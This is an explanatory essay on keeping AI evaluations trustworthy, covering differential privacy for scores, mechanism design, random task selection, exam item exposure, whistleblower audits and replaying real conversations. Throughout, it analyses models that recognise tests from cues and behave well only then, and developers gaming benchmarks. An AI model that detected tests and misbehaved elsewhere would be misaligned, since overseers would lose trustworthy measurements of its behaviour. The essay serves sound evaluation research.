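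Their alternative, Guess and Check, gives tighter guarantees to developers who rarely overfit, instead of assuming the worst case for everyone. For each question, the developer can use any method to propose an estimate and a margin of error, and the evaluator checks the proposal against separate holdout data. If it passes, the developer gets the proposal back and learns little else. If it fails, the developer gets a rounded answer from the holdout data, and later proposals face a stricter check. In experiments, this gave guarantees orders of magnitude better than the worst-case bounds, and it beat splitting even with modest amounts of data.

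Some AI developers restrict answers without any formal guarantee. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents revise other agents. The revising agents never see the held-out cases, and the controlling program extracts only the overall pass rate. On the largest set, which had 100 cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. The paper presents the similar gains as evidence that the improvement was general, but the held-out gain is a net gain of only two cases, which is weak support. Most of the other held-out sets had between four and eight cases. Differential privacy would be impractical at this scale, since a single score on 19 cases with an ε of 1 would need noise of about 5 points.

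### What the guarantees leave out

Differential privacy is designed to protect single items while letting people learn about the dataset as a whole, so its noise can't hide a pattern that runs through a test. Suppose every item in a sabotage test takes place at an invented company. A developer tries ten training methods and keeps the one with the best score after noise is added, but that method teaches the model to behave well at invented companies. Replacing one item wouldn't change the developer's choice, so the score can satisfy the privacy guarantee and still mislead the developer about how the model behaves at real companies.

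Protection also weakens when items resemble each other. If an evaluator writes 20 items from one template, the guarantee is ε for each item but 20ε for the template as a whole. If ε is 0.05, then 20ε is 1, and the probability of an answer can change by a factor of 2.7 for the template, compared with 1.05 for a single item. Counting near-copies as separate items therefore makes a test look better protected than it is.

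The guarantees also cover only what a developer learns through the scores. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* acknowledges that a model that memorised test data during training would bypass the one-bit Ladder. Its agents probably didn't rely on memory, because they improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, but the paper leaves the question open.

The largest gap is that the theorems define the true score as the average over whatever source the evaluator randomly draws test items from. They guarantee that the published score is close to that average. If models can recognise items from that source as tests, the guarantee doesn't extend to their behaviour in real interactions. For the model described earlier, which misbehaved in 2% of tests and 8% of real interactions, a well-protected score would correctly predict about 2% on a new batch of similar tests, and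 no choice of ε would bring it closer to 8%.

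## Can differential privacy remove the incentive to game a test?

Noise and restricted answers limit what a developer learns from a score, but the developer still has a strong incentive to get a high one. Economists study such incentives in mechanism design, where they look for decision rules, called mechanisms, that give self-interested participants no reason to misreport what they know or want.

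Few rules make honesty always the best strategy. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) cites a classic theorem that, if participants may have any preferences, the only non-trivial rule under which honesty is always best is a dictatorship, in which one participant decides everything. Payments make other rules possible, but in general only when the goal is to maximise the participants' total benefit. *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) requires only that participants gain very little by lying.

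Differential privacy can also protect participants' reports instead of test items. Changing one report then changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. If no outcome has a negative value for the participant, their expected benefit also changes by at most that factor, because it is an average over outcomes. With an ε of 0.1, lying can raise the expected benefit by at most about 10.5%. Pai and Roth (2018), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, also give the limit as an amount. If benefits range from 0 to 1 and ε is at most 1, a participant gains at most 2ε by lying. Limiting the gain from lying in this way is called approximate truthfulness.

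The guarantee holds whatever the participants want, and it requires no payments. It also covers collusion, but weakens as the colluding group grows. If *k* participants lie together, the factor rises to e^(*k*ε), which is about 2.7 for ten colluders and an ε of 0.1.

### The exponential mechanism

McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism uses the reports to make good outcomes more likely. It gives each possible outcome *r* a quality score *q*(*r*), computed from the reports, and then draws an outcome at random with probability

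Pr[*r*] ∝ exp( ε *q*(*r*) / (2Δ) )

Here Δ is the most that any outcome's score can change when one report changes. The 2 is there because a changed report can alter both an outcome's weight and the total of all the weights, and each change can use up half of ε.

Suppose a town chooses between two sites for a clinic by counting supporters. One site has 10 supporters and the other has 8. One person can change either count by at most 1, so Δ is 1. If ε is also 1, the weights are e^5 and e^4, or about 148 and 55. The town picks the first site 73% of the time and the second 27%. If one person switches sides, the count becomes 9 to 9 and each site has a 50% chance. The second site's chance has grown by a factor of about 1.9, within the limit of 2.7.

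A 27% chance of choosing the less popular site is high, but it falls quickly as more people take part. With 1,000 supporters against 800, the town could lower ε to 0.1 and still choose the more popular site 99.995% of the time. Pai and Roth give the general guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − β, the quality of the chosen outcome is within (2Δ/ε) × ln(*m*/β) of the best, where *m* is the number of possible outcomes. This limit doesn't depend on how many people take part, so the shortfall matters less in a large group.

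### If no report matters much, why be honest?

The standard objection is that differential privacy weakens the incentive to be honest as much as the incentive to lie. If no single report changes the outcome much, a participant loses almost nothing by lying, and Pai and Roth concede that every possible report is then approximately the best one. Nissim and colleagues showed that participants can still have a reason to lie. In their example, a seller of digital goods asks buyers what the product is worth to them, then chooses a price of 0.5 or 1. Claiming a low value makes the low price slightly more likely, so every buyer does best by claiming a low value.

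Approximate truthfulness limits what each buyer gains by lying alone, but not what the seller loses when all of them act on the same small incentive. Suppose a product is worth a little more than 1 to each of 100 buyers, and the seller sets the price using the exponential mechanism with an ε of 0.1 and revenue as the quality score. If everyone is honest, the seller charges the high price 92.4% of the time. One liar lowers this to 92.1%, a tiny gain for that buyer. If all 100 lie, the seller charges the high price only 7.6% of the time, and expected revenue falls from 96 to 54.

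### Making lies costly

Nissim and colleagues responded by having the seller choose randomly between two mechanisms. The seller usually uses the exponential mechanism, but with a small probability *p* instead picks a price at random and makes all the buyers act as though their reports were true. Suppose the product is worth either 0.75 or 1.25 to each buyer. If the random price is 1, a buyer who falsely claimed the lower value can't buy, and misses out on a gain of 0.25. A buyer who falsely claimed the higher value has to buy at a loss of 0.25. Honest buyers lose nothing, because the rule makes them do what they would have done anyway.

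Let γ be the smallest loss that any lie causes at the price that exposes it, and *m* the number of possible prices. Honesty is then strictly best if

*p* × γ / *m* ≥ 2ε

The left side is the least a liar can expect to lose from the punishment, and the right side is the most a liar can gain from the private mechanism. With two prices, a γ of 0.25 and a 10% chance of punishment, ε can be at most 0.00625. At that limit, the private mechanism would pick the better price only 54% of the time with 100 buyers who all value the product at 1.25, but almost always with 10,000 such buyers. In general, the loss from using the lottery shrinks roughly in proportion to √(ln *n*/*n*) for *n* participants.

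Punishment alone isn't enough to prevent lying. Nissim and colleagues describe a market in which a single honest report of a high value raises the price for everyone, so a buyer gains far more by hiding a high value than they lose from a rare punishment. Privacy keeps the gain from lying small enough for a mild punishment to outweigh it. The method also requires that the number of possible outcomes not grow too quickly with the number of participants. People with different preferences must also act differently under at least one outcome, because otherwise no punishment could separate honest participants from liars.

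In *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness*, Leung and Lui (2012) proposed a simpler deterrent for reports that can be checked, such as a home address or an income. The organiser checks a random share of the participants and fines anyone who lied. Honesty is best if the share multiplied by the fine is at least ε, the most a participant can gain by lying. If groups of up to ten may collude and the fine is 10,000ε, checking one participant in a thousand is enough. Leung and Lui point out that without approximate truthfulness, the organiser might need more checks than it could afford or fines too large to enforce.

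Huang and Kannan (2012) proved in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* that payments can make the exponential mechanism itself exactly truthful. They use the participants' total benefit as the quality score. The mechanism's probabilities then maximise the expected total benefit plus 2/ε times the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the outcomes. Huang and Kannan set each participant's payment so that their expected benefit, after paying, equals this sum minus an amount that their report can't affect. Reporting truthfully makes the mechanism maximise this sum, so no participant can gain by lying.

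This result keeps the privacy guarantee, which the lottery generally loses because it makes people act on their reports. But it works only when the goal is to maximize the participants' total benefit. A safety regulator has a different goal, since blocking a dangerous model usually makes its developer worse off.

### When one participant's outcome has to depend on their report

A single auction price can be good without depending much on any one bidder, but some decisions have to depend heavily on each person. *Private Matchings and Allocations* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2013) considers two kinds of goods, with enough copies for everyone, and people who each want only one kind. A good allocation gives people what they want, so anyone who sees it can work out their preferences. The paper therefore calls such problems "plainly impossible to solve under differential privacy". With an ε of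 0.1, a rule that treats both kinds of people alike can give them the right good at most 52.5% of the time, only slightly better than a coin toss.

A higher ε helps only by giving up the protection. Huang and Kannan proved that when *n* different items are auctioned to *n* bidders, a private mechanism can come within *n*/10 of the best total benefit only if ε grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of *n*. This holds even if the mechanism isn't designed to encourage honesty.

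Researchers avoid the problem with a weaker guarantee called joint differential privacy. A participant's report may change their own outcome by any amount, but it must barely change everyone else's outcomes, taken together. According to *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), the definition came from mechanism design, and researchers quickly saw that they could also use it for matching and allocation. Hsu and colleagues used it to allocate goods almost optimally when there are enough identical copies of each.

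Pai and Roth illustrate the incentives with a navigation service that most drivers in a city use. Each driver's route has to depend on the destination they report. But if a false destination barely changes anyone else's route, a driver who lies can't clear the roads and mostly just gets directions to the wrong place.

### A private release test would be useless

The work on private mechanisms deals with auctions, public projects and similar decisions, not AI evaluations. Its implications for AI evaluations follow from the definitions, and nobody appears to have tested them in practice.

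A model being tested for its own release is more like the person waiting for the right good than the bidder in a large auction. Suppose the evaluator treats all of the model's behaviour in the test as one report and makes the release decision differentially private with an ε of 0.1. The probabilities of releasing a safe model and an unsafe one can then differ by a factor of at most 1.105, and so can the probabilities of blocking them. If the evaluator blocks 10% of safe models, it can block at most 11.05% of unsafe ones, so it releases at least 88.9% of them.

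The table shows the best any test could do at different values of ε if it were equally reliable for safe and unsafe models.

| ε | Largest factor | Chance of releasing a safe model | Chance of releasing an unsafe model | Gain from imitating a safe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 5.0 points |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46.2 points |
| 3 | 20 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 90.5 points |
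| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 98.7 points |

The last column is the difference between the two before it. If an unsafe model behaves in the test exactly as a safe one would, the evaluator sees the same evidence, so the model has the same chance of release. The better the test separates safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour, the more an unsafe model gains by faking safe behaviour. No choice of noise can avoid this, because the separation and the gain are the same quantity.

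The evaluator could instead protect each answer separately. With 500 answers and an ε of 0.01 for each, faking one answer changes the release probability by a factor of at most 1.01. The guarantee for the whole set is weaker, with an ε of 500 × 0.01 = 5, so the test can be as informative as the last row of the table. This removes most of the incentive to fake a few answers. But a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test may fake all 500 and can gain up to 98.7 points.

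Joint differential privacy doesn't help either. It would let a model's own result depend freely on its behaviour, as a useful test must, but it gives no reason for honesty here. A driver who lies about their destination gets directions to the wrong place, but developers want their models released whether the models are safe or not.

### Could punishment replace privacy?

The lottery's punishment could work for some claims about capabilities. Suppose a company understates its model's hacking ability to avoid expensive safeguards. A regulator could hold it to the claim by forbidding it to sell the model for security work. The ban would deprive a dishonest company of valuable customers but have little effect on an honest one. The punishment doesn't work for claims about a model's tendencies, because the evaluator would have to make the model behave as safely in real use as it did in the test,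 and an evaluator who could do that would have little need for the test.

Fines work only if somebody later discovers the lie, perhaps by monitoring the model after release. They would also have to be much larger than in Leung and Lui's scheme, because gaming an informative test brings a large gain. If release is worth $100 million to a company and monitoring catches one unsafe model in ten, the fine would have to be at least $1 billion. It would also come after the model had been in use, which is too late if the harm is serious.

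Even when privacy leaves only a small incentive to game a test, that incentive may be enough to change an AI model. Leung and Lui expect people to be honest under approximate truthfulness because a profitable lie can be hard to work out and lying can be psychologically unpleasant. Neither reason obviously applies to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned more reward. Over many thousands of episodes, even a slight average advantage could shape a model's behaviour, though random variation in the rewards might hide a very small one. In the pricing example, the buyers' slight incentive to lie was enough to cost the seller almost half its revenue.

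### Decisions that pool many results

The original idea fits better when one shared decision depends on many results. Suppose a regulator has to choose one of two safeguards for a whole industry and has test results from 200 independent developers, of which 130 favour the first safeguard and 70 the second. With an ε of 0.1, the exponential mechanism picks the first 95.3% of the time. A developer who falsifies one result to favour the second lowers this to 94.8%, so they have little reason to do it.

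But few companies build the most advanced models. If only five developers reported and all of them favoured the same safeguard, the mechanism would choose it 56% of the time. Counting every model as a separate participant would raise that percentage but weaken the protection, since one company can submit many models. If each of Meta's 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena had counted as a participant with an ε of 0.1, Meta could have changed the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^2.7, or about 15.

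Pooling also removes only the incentive to influence the shared decision. If the regulator uses the same results to decide which models to release, each developer still has a strong reason to make its own model look safe.

### Protecting the evaluator's secrets instead

Evaluators can avoid the conflict by protecting the test items, because a useful result has to depend on how the model behaves but doesn't have to depend much on any single item. Suppose an evaluator wants to announce which of two models did better on a 5,000-item test without publishing their scores. One model got 4,000 items right and the other 3,900. Replacing one item changes each total by at most 1, so Δ is 1. With an ε of 0.1, the exponential mechanism names the better model 99.3% of the time. On a 500-item test with scores of 400 and 390, the same ε would lead it to name the better model only 62% of the time.

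Like noisy scores, differential privacy protects single test items but not patterns that run through the whole test. Developers can therefore still gain by training a model to behave well whenever it recognises a test.

An evaluator could protect graders in a similar way. If many graders contribute to a result and replacing any one of them barely changes it, a developer gains little by learning one grader's preferences. But the graders may share a preference, for example because they are all copies of one language model. A tested model that learned this preference in training could satisfy all of them, and the privacy guarantee for a single grader would not prevent this.

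## Does choosing tests at random help?

The random checks and fines that Leung and Lui proposed follow a general rule for inspections, which deter anyone who weighs costs against benefits if

probability of a check × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose a developer has promised a regulator 20 safety measures, and leaving out any one of them saves $1 million. The regulator can check only two. If the developer knows which two, it can leave out the other 18 and save $18 million at no risk. If the regulator picks two at random, each measure has a one-in-ten chance of being checked. A penalty of more than $10 million for each missing measure then makes leaving out any measure unprofitable on average.

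The developer has to believe that the regulator will carry out the plan. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) describe the inspector as a leader who announces a strategy and commits to it. Checks can also fail to deter omissions if they are spread over too many measures. If the penalty is $12 million and the regulator can check only one measure out of 20, the expected penalty for an omission is $0.6 million, which is too little to deter anyone. The regulator would do better to name ten measures publicly and check one of those, which raises the expected penalty for omitting one of the ten to $1.2 million.

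In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) found that concentrated checks of this kind at random times can be part of the best strategy for police. Traffic data from Belgium supported their theory.

An AI evaluator usually can't fine a developer, so the penalty for neglecting something is a low score on it. The developer gains whatever it saves by training only for the test.

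### Rewarding abilities that the evaluator can't test

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an evaluator that knows only some of the tasks that matter. The developer may know about others, such as a safety problem that only its private tests have revealed. A task can be a single prompt or a whole benchmark, and each model has a fixed score on each task. A model's value to society is its average score, weighted by each task's importance.

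A published, fixed set of tasks provably can't guarantee the best model for society if it leaves out anything that matters. The developer's score depends only on the published tasks, so the developer chooses the model that does best on them. But an omitted task could always matter more than all the published ones, and a different model could do best on it. This is a worst-case result, and a fixed benchmark can still work well if the abilities it measures improve along with the ones it omits.

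Now suppose the evaluator waits until the developer has chosen a model, then secretly draws one task at random and publishes the score on that task. The developer doesn't know which tasks the evaluator has. To maximise its expected score, it has to do well on average across every task it thinks might come up. Society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is then at most

4*B* × TV(μ, π)

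Here μ is the true importance of each task, π is the probability the developer gives to each task, and *B* is the largest difference between any two models' scores on the same task. TV is the total variation distance, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. If coding makes up 60% of what matters and translation 40%, but the developer gives each a probability of 50%, the distance is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.4*B*. The loss can never exceed *B*, so the limit is informative only if the distance is below 0.25.

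This benefit comes more from what the developer doesn't know than from the random draw. If the evaluator drew from a published list, the developer would train for the whole list and nothing beyond it. With a secret draw, the developer has reason to train other abilities only if it overestimates what the evaluator can test. Secrecy also helps little if the hidden choices are easy to guess, like the standard settings in Gallego's cryptography tasks.

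### Each round reveals part of the pool

A score based on one task is very noisy. Drawing *k* tasks and averaging the results reduces the variance to roughly 1/*k* of its single-task value, but it also shows the developer more of the pool.

Truong and colleagues considered a developer that starts with correct beliefs about what matters and sees the tasks after each round. Once it has seen *m* of them, its belief is a weighted average of its original belief and the mix of tasks it has seen. The weight on what it has seen is *m*/(*m* + |*F*|), where |*F*| is the number of tasks that exist. The loss is therefore at most

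4*Bm* / (*m* + |*F*|)

The table applies this limit to 1,000 tasks over ten rounds, assuming that the evaluator has all 1,000 and that a model's scores on them have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Tasks per round | Tasks drawn in ten rounds | Limit on the loss | Typical error in each round's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.04*B* | 20 points |
| 5 | 50 | 0.19*B* | 8.9 points |
| 20 | 200 | 0.67*B* | 4.4 points |
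| 50 | 500 | None, because the formula exceeds *B* | 2.8 points |

With a pool this small, an evaluator that tries both to score precisely and to keep the developer from learning about its tasks can't do either well. But this limit accounts for the possibility that the tasks represent the real world very badly. If they were representative, a developer that learned about them would still be training for roughly the right things.

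### A simulation with eight skills

To test the theory, Truong and colleagues used the results of 48 models on the 13,542 questions of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated eight underlying skills and how much each question relied on each skill. They then ran a simulation with 400 tasks. The evaluator knew 90 of them, which relied on only four of the skills. The developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight.

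When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer neglected the other four skills, and publishing more tasks didn't fix this. When the evaluator drew its tasks in secret, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks built a model close to the best one for society. Secrecy helped less when the developer knew about fewer skills.

This experiment was a simulation, so nobody trained a real model. Its fixed budget also means improving one skill always leaves less for another. If real models' abilities tend to improve together, training for published tasks does less harm than it does in the simulation.

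### Adding what the test leaves out

In simulations of 200 rounds, the loss kept growing when the evaluator never changed its mix of tasks. The remedy is to keep adding tasks from neglected areas. In each round, the evaluator looks for a gap, for example by following up user complaints about failures that its tests didn't predict, and moves a share ρ of the test's weight to tasks near that gap. If ρ is 0.1, about 12% of the test's weight follows the original mix after 20 rounds, so much of what the developer learned about the old mix is out of date.

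With this correction, the loss first rose and then fell. The total loss over 200 rounds was at least 90 times as large in the worst settings as in the best ones. The worst settings combined many tasks per round with slow correction, a combination that Truong and colleagues say is the default for many benchmarks. Their proof doesn't show that the loss will reach zero, because the evaluator finds gaps partly by luck and fills them only approximately.

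They also derived a formula for the best number of tasks per round, which weights the variance of the score and the limit on the loss equally. For 1,000 tasks, a ρ of 0.1 and the same 20-point spread in scores, the formula gives about two. It is only a rough guide. In one simulation it gave about 12 tasks when 34 worked best, although a wide range of numbers did almost as well.

Fresh questions alone don't provide this correction. LiveBench, a public benchmark, adds questions based on recent sources every month, so models can't have memorised the answers. But if the new questions test the same abilities as the old ones, a developer can still train for those abilities and neglect the rest. Covering new abilities takes more work. HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

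### When secrecy helps

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the case for secrecy to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study everything if they couldn't predict what the exam would cover. In the paper's model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, but only the worker knows which one he finds easier. If the employer publishes how much each task pays, the worker puts too much of his effort into the easier one.

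Suppose the employer instead promises to flip a coin after the work is done to decide which task pays $10 an hour and which pays $2. A worker who spends ten hours on his favourite task earns either $100 or $20. If he spends five hours on each, he earns $60 however the coin lands. Both choices average $60, so a worker who dislikes risk has a reason to balance his effort.

The employer also has to pay such a worker more to accept the uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues found that the coin flip can beat every published scheme in their model, for example when the worker only slightly prefers one task. A published scheme is better if the employer already knows the worker's preference, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough to balance his effort, or if the employer doesn't much need both tasks done.

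*Strategic Evaluation* doesn't need to assume that the developer dislikes risk, because society in its model cares only about the average score. But safety often depends on the weakest point. Suppose a model has to resist ten kinds of attack, and one of them is very expensive to defend against. A developer that cares only about its expected score on one random attack can ignore the expensive one and lose at most a tenth of the maximum score. A real attacker could then exploit that weakness. To make the developer fix it, the evaluator would need a much larger penalty for failing, as in the inspection argument.

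### Randomising the decision

An evaluator could also make its decisions partly random. Economists and computer scientists study this in strategic classification, where people can change their details to get a better decision but lose something by doing so. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which half the applicants are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to each applicant, and an unqualified applicant loses 0.5 by making themselves look qualified.

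If the rule accepts everyone who looks qualified, all the unqualified applicants fake, and the rule is right only half the time. Suppose the rule also accepts, at random, half of the applicants who look unqualified. Faking now raises an applicant's chance of acceptance by only 0.5, which isn't enough to be worth the effort. Nobody fakes, and the rule is right 75% of the time.

But once nobody fakes, the decision-maker can see who is qualified and has a reason to reject everyone else. Applicants who expect this will fake again, so the scheme works only if the decision-maker can't break its promise. A safety regulator would have to release half of the models that openly failed its test, which would be hard to justify if they were dangerous.

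Braverman and Garg suggest making the information noisier instead, since a decision-maker can't act on details it never sees. They found examples in which noise improved accuracy, but all their results concern decisions based on a single characteristic.

### When secrecy backfires

Hiding the rule can hurt people who would have met it honestly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studied a lender that sets a higher standard because it expects applicants to improve their details. This works if creditworthy applicants know what to improve, but when the rule is secret, they have to guess it from decisions about other people, and a small error can leave them just short of the standard.

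The researchers simulated this with about 20,000 loan records from Prosper, a lending website. When applicants had seen only a few earlier decisions, secrecy made the lender's decisions about 9 percentage points less accurate than publishing the rule. Even when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions, accuracy was about 4 points lower with secrecy. One applicant would have received a loan with her true details, but nearly all of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and was refused too.

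Ghalme and colleagues also describe cases in which secrecy improves accuracy, and the comparison assumes that the lender designs its rule for applicants who know it. Still, an AI developer could make the same kind of mistake. If it wrongly guesses that a secret safety test rewards frequent refusals, it might train its model to refuse harmless requests and then fail the test. An evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing the behaviour it wants and hiding only the test tasks.

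### Limiting how often each question appears

Organisations that test people have long had to reuse questions without letting them leak. *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* (1993), a report by the US company Educational Testing Service (ETS), explains that computerised exams need new protections because question pools are expensive and testing can go on all year. These exams are often adaptive, meaning the computer chooses each question to suit the candidate's ability. If it always chooses the most informative question, many candidates see the same questions.

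A year later, Kaplan, a company that prepares students for exams, showed how quickly a pool of questions can leak. It sent 20 employees to take the computerised GRE, an ETS exam for admission to graduate school, and asked them to remember what they could. They recovered 70–80% of the questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). ETS briefly suspended the exam and promised to show each question to a smaller share of students.

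Showing each person a smaller share of the pool slows the leak. If each of 20 people sees a random 10% of the pool and remembers all of it, together they recover 88% (1 − 0.9^20). If each sees 2%, they recover 33%. *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing*, by van der Linden and Choi, describes a method that makes questions temporarily unavailable at random and adjusts the probabilities to keep each question below a fixed exposure rate. The computer sometimes has to skip the most informative question, so the exam may need to be longer.

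Showing each question to only a few candidates can't protect it if candidates share it widely. CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters* reported that ETS suspended the computerised GRE in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea after finding questions still in use on websites. The South China Morning Post reported that average verbal scores there had risen by as much as 100 points.

Researchers have applied adaptive testing to AI models too. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), the average question went to fewer than 12% of the models, and different models' tests overlapped by about 10% to 25%. But one developer can submit many models and keep perfect records of any test that runs on its own servers. If 20 of its models each saw an independently chosen 12% of the pool, the developer would collect about 92% of the questions. In practice, models of similar ability would probably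 get many of the same questions, so the developer would collect fewer but could prepare for the ones most likely to be used again.

### Random audits that protect informants

Randomness can also hide why an evaluator chose to investigate a particular company. An audit soon after an employee confidentially reports a safety problem can reveal that somebody made a report. In *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, Richter and Kusner (2026) used a form of differential privacy to design a way of choosing audits that protects each report. Adding or removing one report changes the probability of any set of audit sequences by at most δ. The company's chance of correctly guessing whether someone filed that report can then rise by at most δ/2.

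The obvious method is to audit a random company some of the time and the company with the most reports the rest of the time. Richter and Kusner proved that this barely beats always choosing at random. With ten companies and a δ of 0.1, the auditor has to choose at random at least 89% of the time. It therefore audits the most-reported company at most 20% of the time, including random picks, compared with 10% by chance.

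Their alternative adds noise to a running count of reports about each company, then audits the company with the highest noisy count. A company with many more reports than the others will usually still come first, but a single report seldom changes which company is audited. The noise needed for a given δ grows in proportion to √(log *T*) for *T* audits, so going from 10 audits to 1,000 raises it by only about 73%. Three reports from the same person allow a change of 3δ.

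This would suit AI companies, where employees may notice a danger long before outsiders do. But it hides only what led to the audit, so the company still sees the audit itself.

### Random tests still look like tests

Random selection affects developers and models differently because they make their choices at different times. A developer has to train its model before the evaluator draws the tasks, so preparing for only a few possible tasks risks a low score. The model responds after seeing the task, so if it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, it doesn't matter which test the evaluator picks.

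In the formula for the test–deployment gap, (*q* − *r*) × (*h* − *f*), *h* is the share of tests that the model recognises. If the model recognises 80% of the tasks in a pool, it will also recognise 80% of a random selection on average, so the expected gap stays the same. *Strategic Evaluation* doesn't cover this case, because its theory gives each model one fixed score on each task, whether or not the model is being tested.

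Random inspection has the same weakness. A driver whose car can detect every speed camera can speed everywhere else without being caught, however randomly the police place the cameras. Suppose 1% of a model's interactions are tests and it recognises all of them. The model can then be sure that no other interaction is a test, so no penalty can deter misbehaviour there. If the model couldn't tell tests from other interactions, each interaction would have a 1% chance of being a test, and a penalty more than 100 times the gain from misbehaving would deter a model that weighs such penalties.

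## Can a test be made to look like ordinary use?

If test inputs and real inputs came from the same distribution, no model, however capable, could treat them differently. An input means everything that reaches the model, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, files and the results of tool calls. Evaluators can't match the two distributions exactly, but they can work out how much an imperfect match helps.

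### How close is close enough?

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a test presents the model with input *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability of the same input in real use. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ × Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no input in common. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any set of inputs.

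Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *b*(*x*) on input *x*. Its misbehaviour rate is Σ *P*(*x*)*b*(*x*) in tests and Σ *Q*(*x*)*b*(*x*) in real use. Since *b*(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, the real rate exceeds the test rate by the most when the model misbehaves on every input that is likelier in real use and on no others. The difference then equals the total variation distance, so for any model and any behaviour,

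test–deployment gap ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

The gap given by the earlier formula, (*q* − *r*) × (*h* − *f*), never exceeds this limit. This is because *q* − *r* can't be more than 1, and *h* − *f* is the difference between the probabilities of one particular set of inputs, the ones the model flags as tests.

If the distance is 0.05 and a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, it misbehaves in at most 6% of real interactions. This bound is useful for a common fault, such as overstating how much work the model has finished, but almost useless for a behaviour that must occur in fewer than one in a million interactions, because the distance would also have to be about one in a million.

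Nobody can calculate the distance between the distributions of test conversations and ordinary ones, because there are far too many possible inputs. Evaluators can only check whether a detector can tell the two apart. If it can, the distributions differ, but failure doesn't show that they match, because a better detector might succeed.

### Small cues add up

Suppose 1% of a model's inputs are tests, and the model notices a cue that is 20 times as common in tests as in real use. The odds of a test rise from 1:99 to 20:99, so the model's estimate of the chance that it is being tested should rise from 1% to 17%. Real use is still much more likely, but a model that behaves well whenever it sees at least a 10% chance of being tested would now do so.

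Weaker cues can have the same effect over a long session. If each of 20 independent steps contains a cue that is only 1.2 times as likely in tests as in real use, the odds rise by a factor of 1.2^20, or about 38, and the belief reaches 28%. After 40 such steps it reaches 94%. Real cues are rarely independent, since a simulator that repeats the same mistake ten times provides little more evidence than one that makes it once. Some steps will also point towards real use. Still, a disguise that works for a short chat may fail in a coding session with hundreds of tool calls.

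The situation itself can also be a cue. If models seldom get a chance to sabotage safety research outside tests, a model that gets one has good reason to suspect a test, even if every file and message is realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) call this task-driven awareness and distinguish it from environment-driven awareness, which comes from flaws in the simulation, such as an implausible user or a fake-looking tool result. Evaluators can reduce environment-driven awareness by improving the simulation, but they often can't remove task-driven awareness without changing what they are testing.

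Souly and colleagues point out that a test is not necessarily misleading when its tasks make the model suspect it is being tested. If the same tasks came up equally often in real use, the model would be just as suspicious there and would presumably behave the same way.

### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to get realistic inputs is to take them from real users. OpenAI researchers described a method of this kind, which they called production evaluations, in December 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, developed it into a way of forecasting how often a new model will misbehave:

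1. Take recent conversations with an older model and remove information that identifies the users.
2. Pick one of the user's messages at random and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and use AI graders to count the familiar kinds.
5. After release, repeat the count on real conversations to check the forecast.

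In a replayed conversation, the model sees a genuine exchange up to the point where it replies, so cues from a simulated user can't accumulate. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts. It labelled as evaluations 98.9–100% of transcripts from traditional tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). In the earlier formula, *h* − *f* is at least 0.93 for traditional tests and about zero for replayed conversations.

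That comparison was a best case because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model continues conversations containing an older model's replies, and Li and colleagues found with EvalDetectBench that the style of those replies can remain after replay and affect whether a transcript looks real. The forecast for GPT-5.4, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, is somewhat reassuring. It predicted that GPT-5.4's reasoning would mention being in an evaluation in 2.7 replies per 100,000, and the actual rate was 2.2. However, these rates count only explicit remarks.

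Williams and colleagues compared the replay forecasts with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. When the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual tests did so in seven. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

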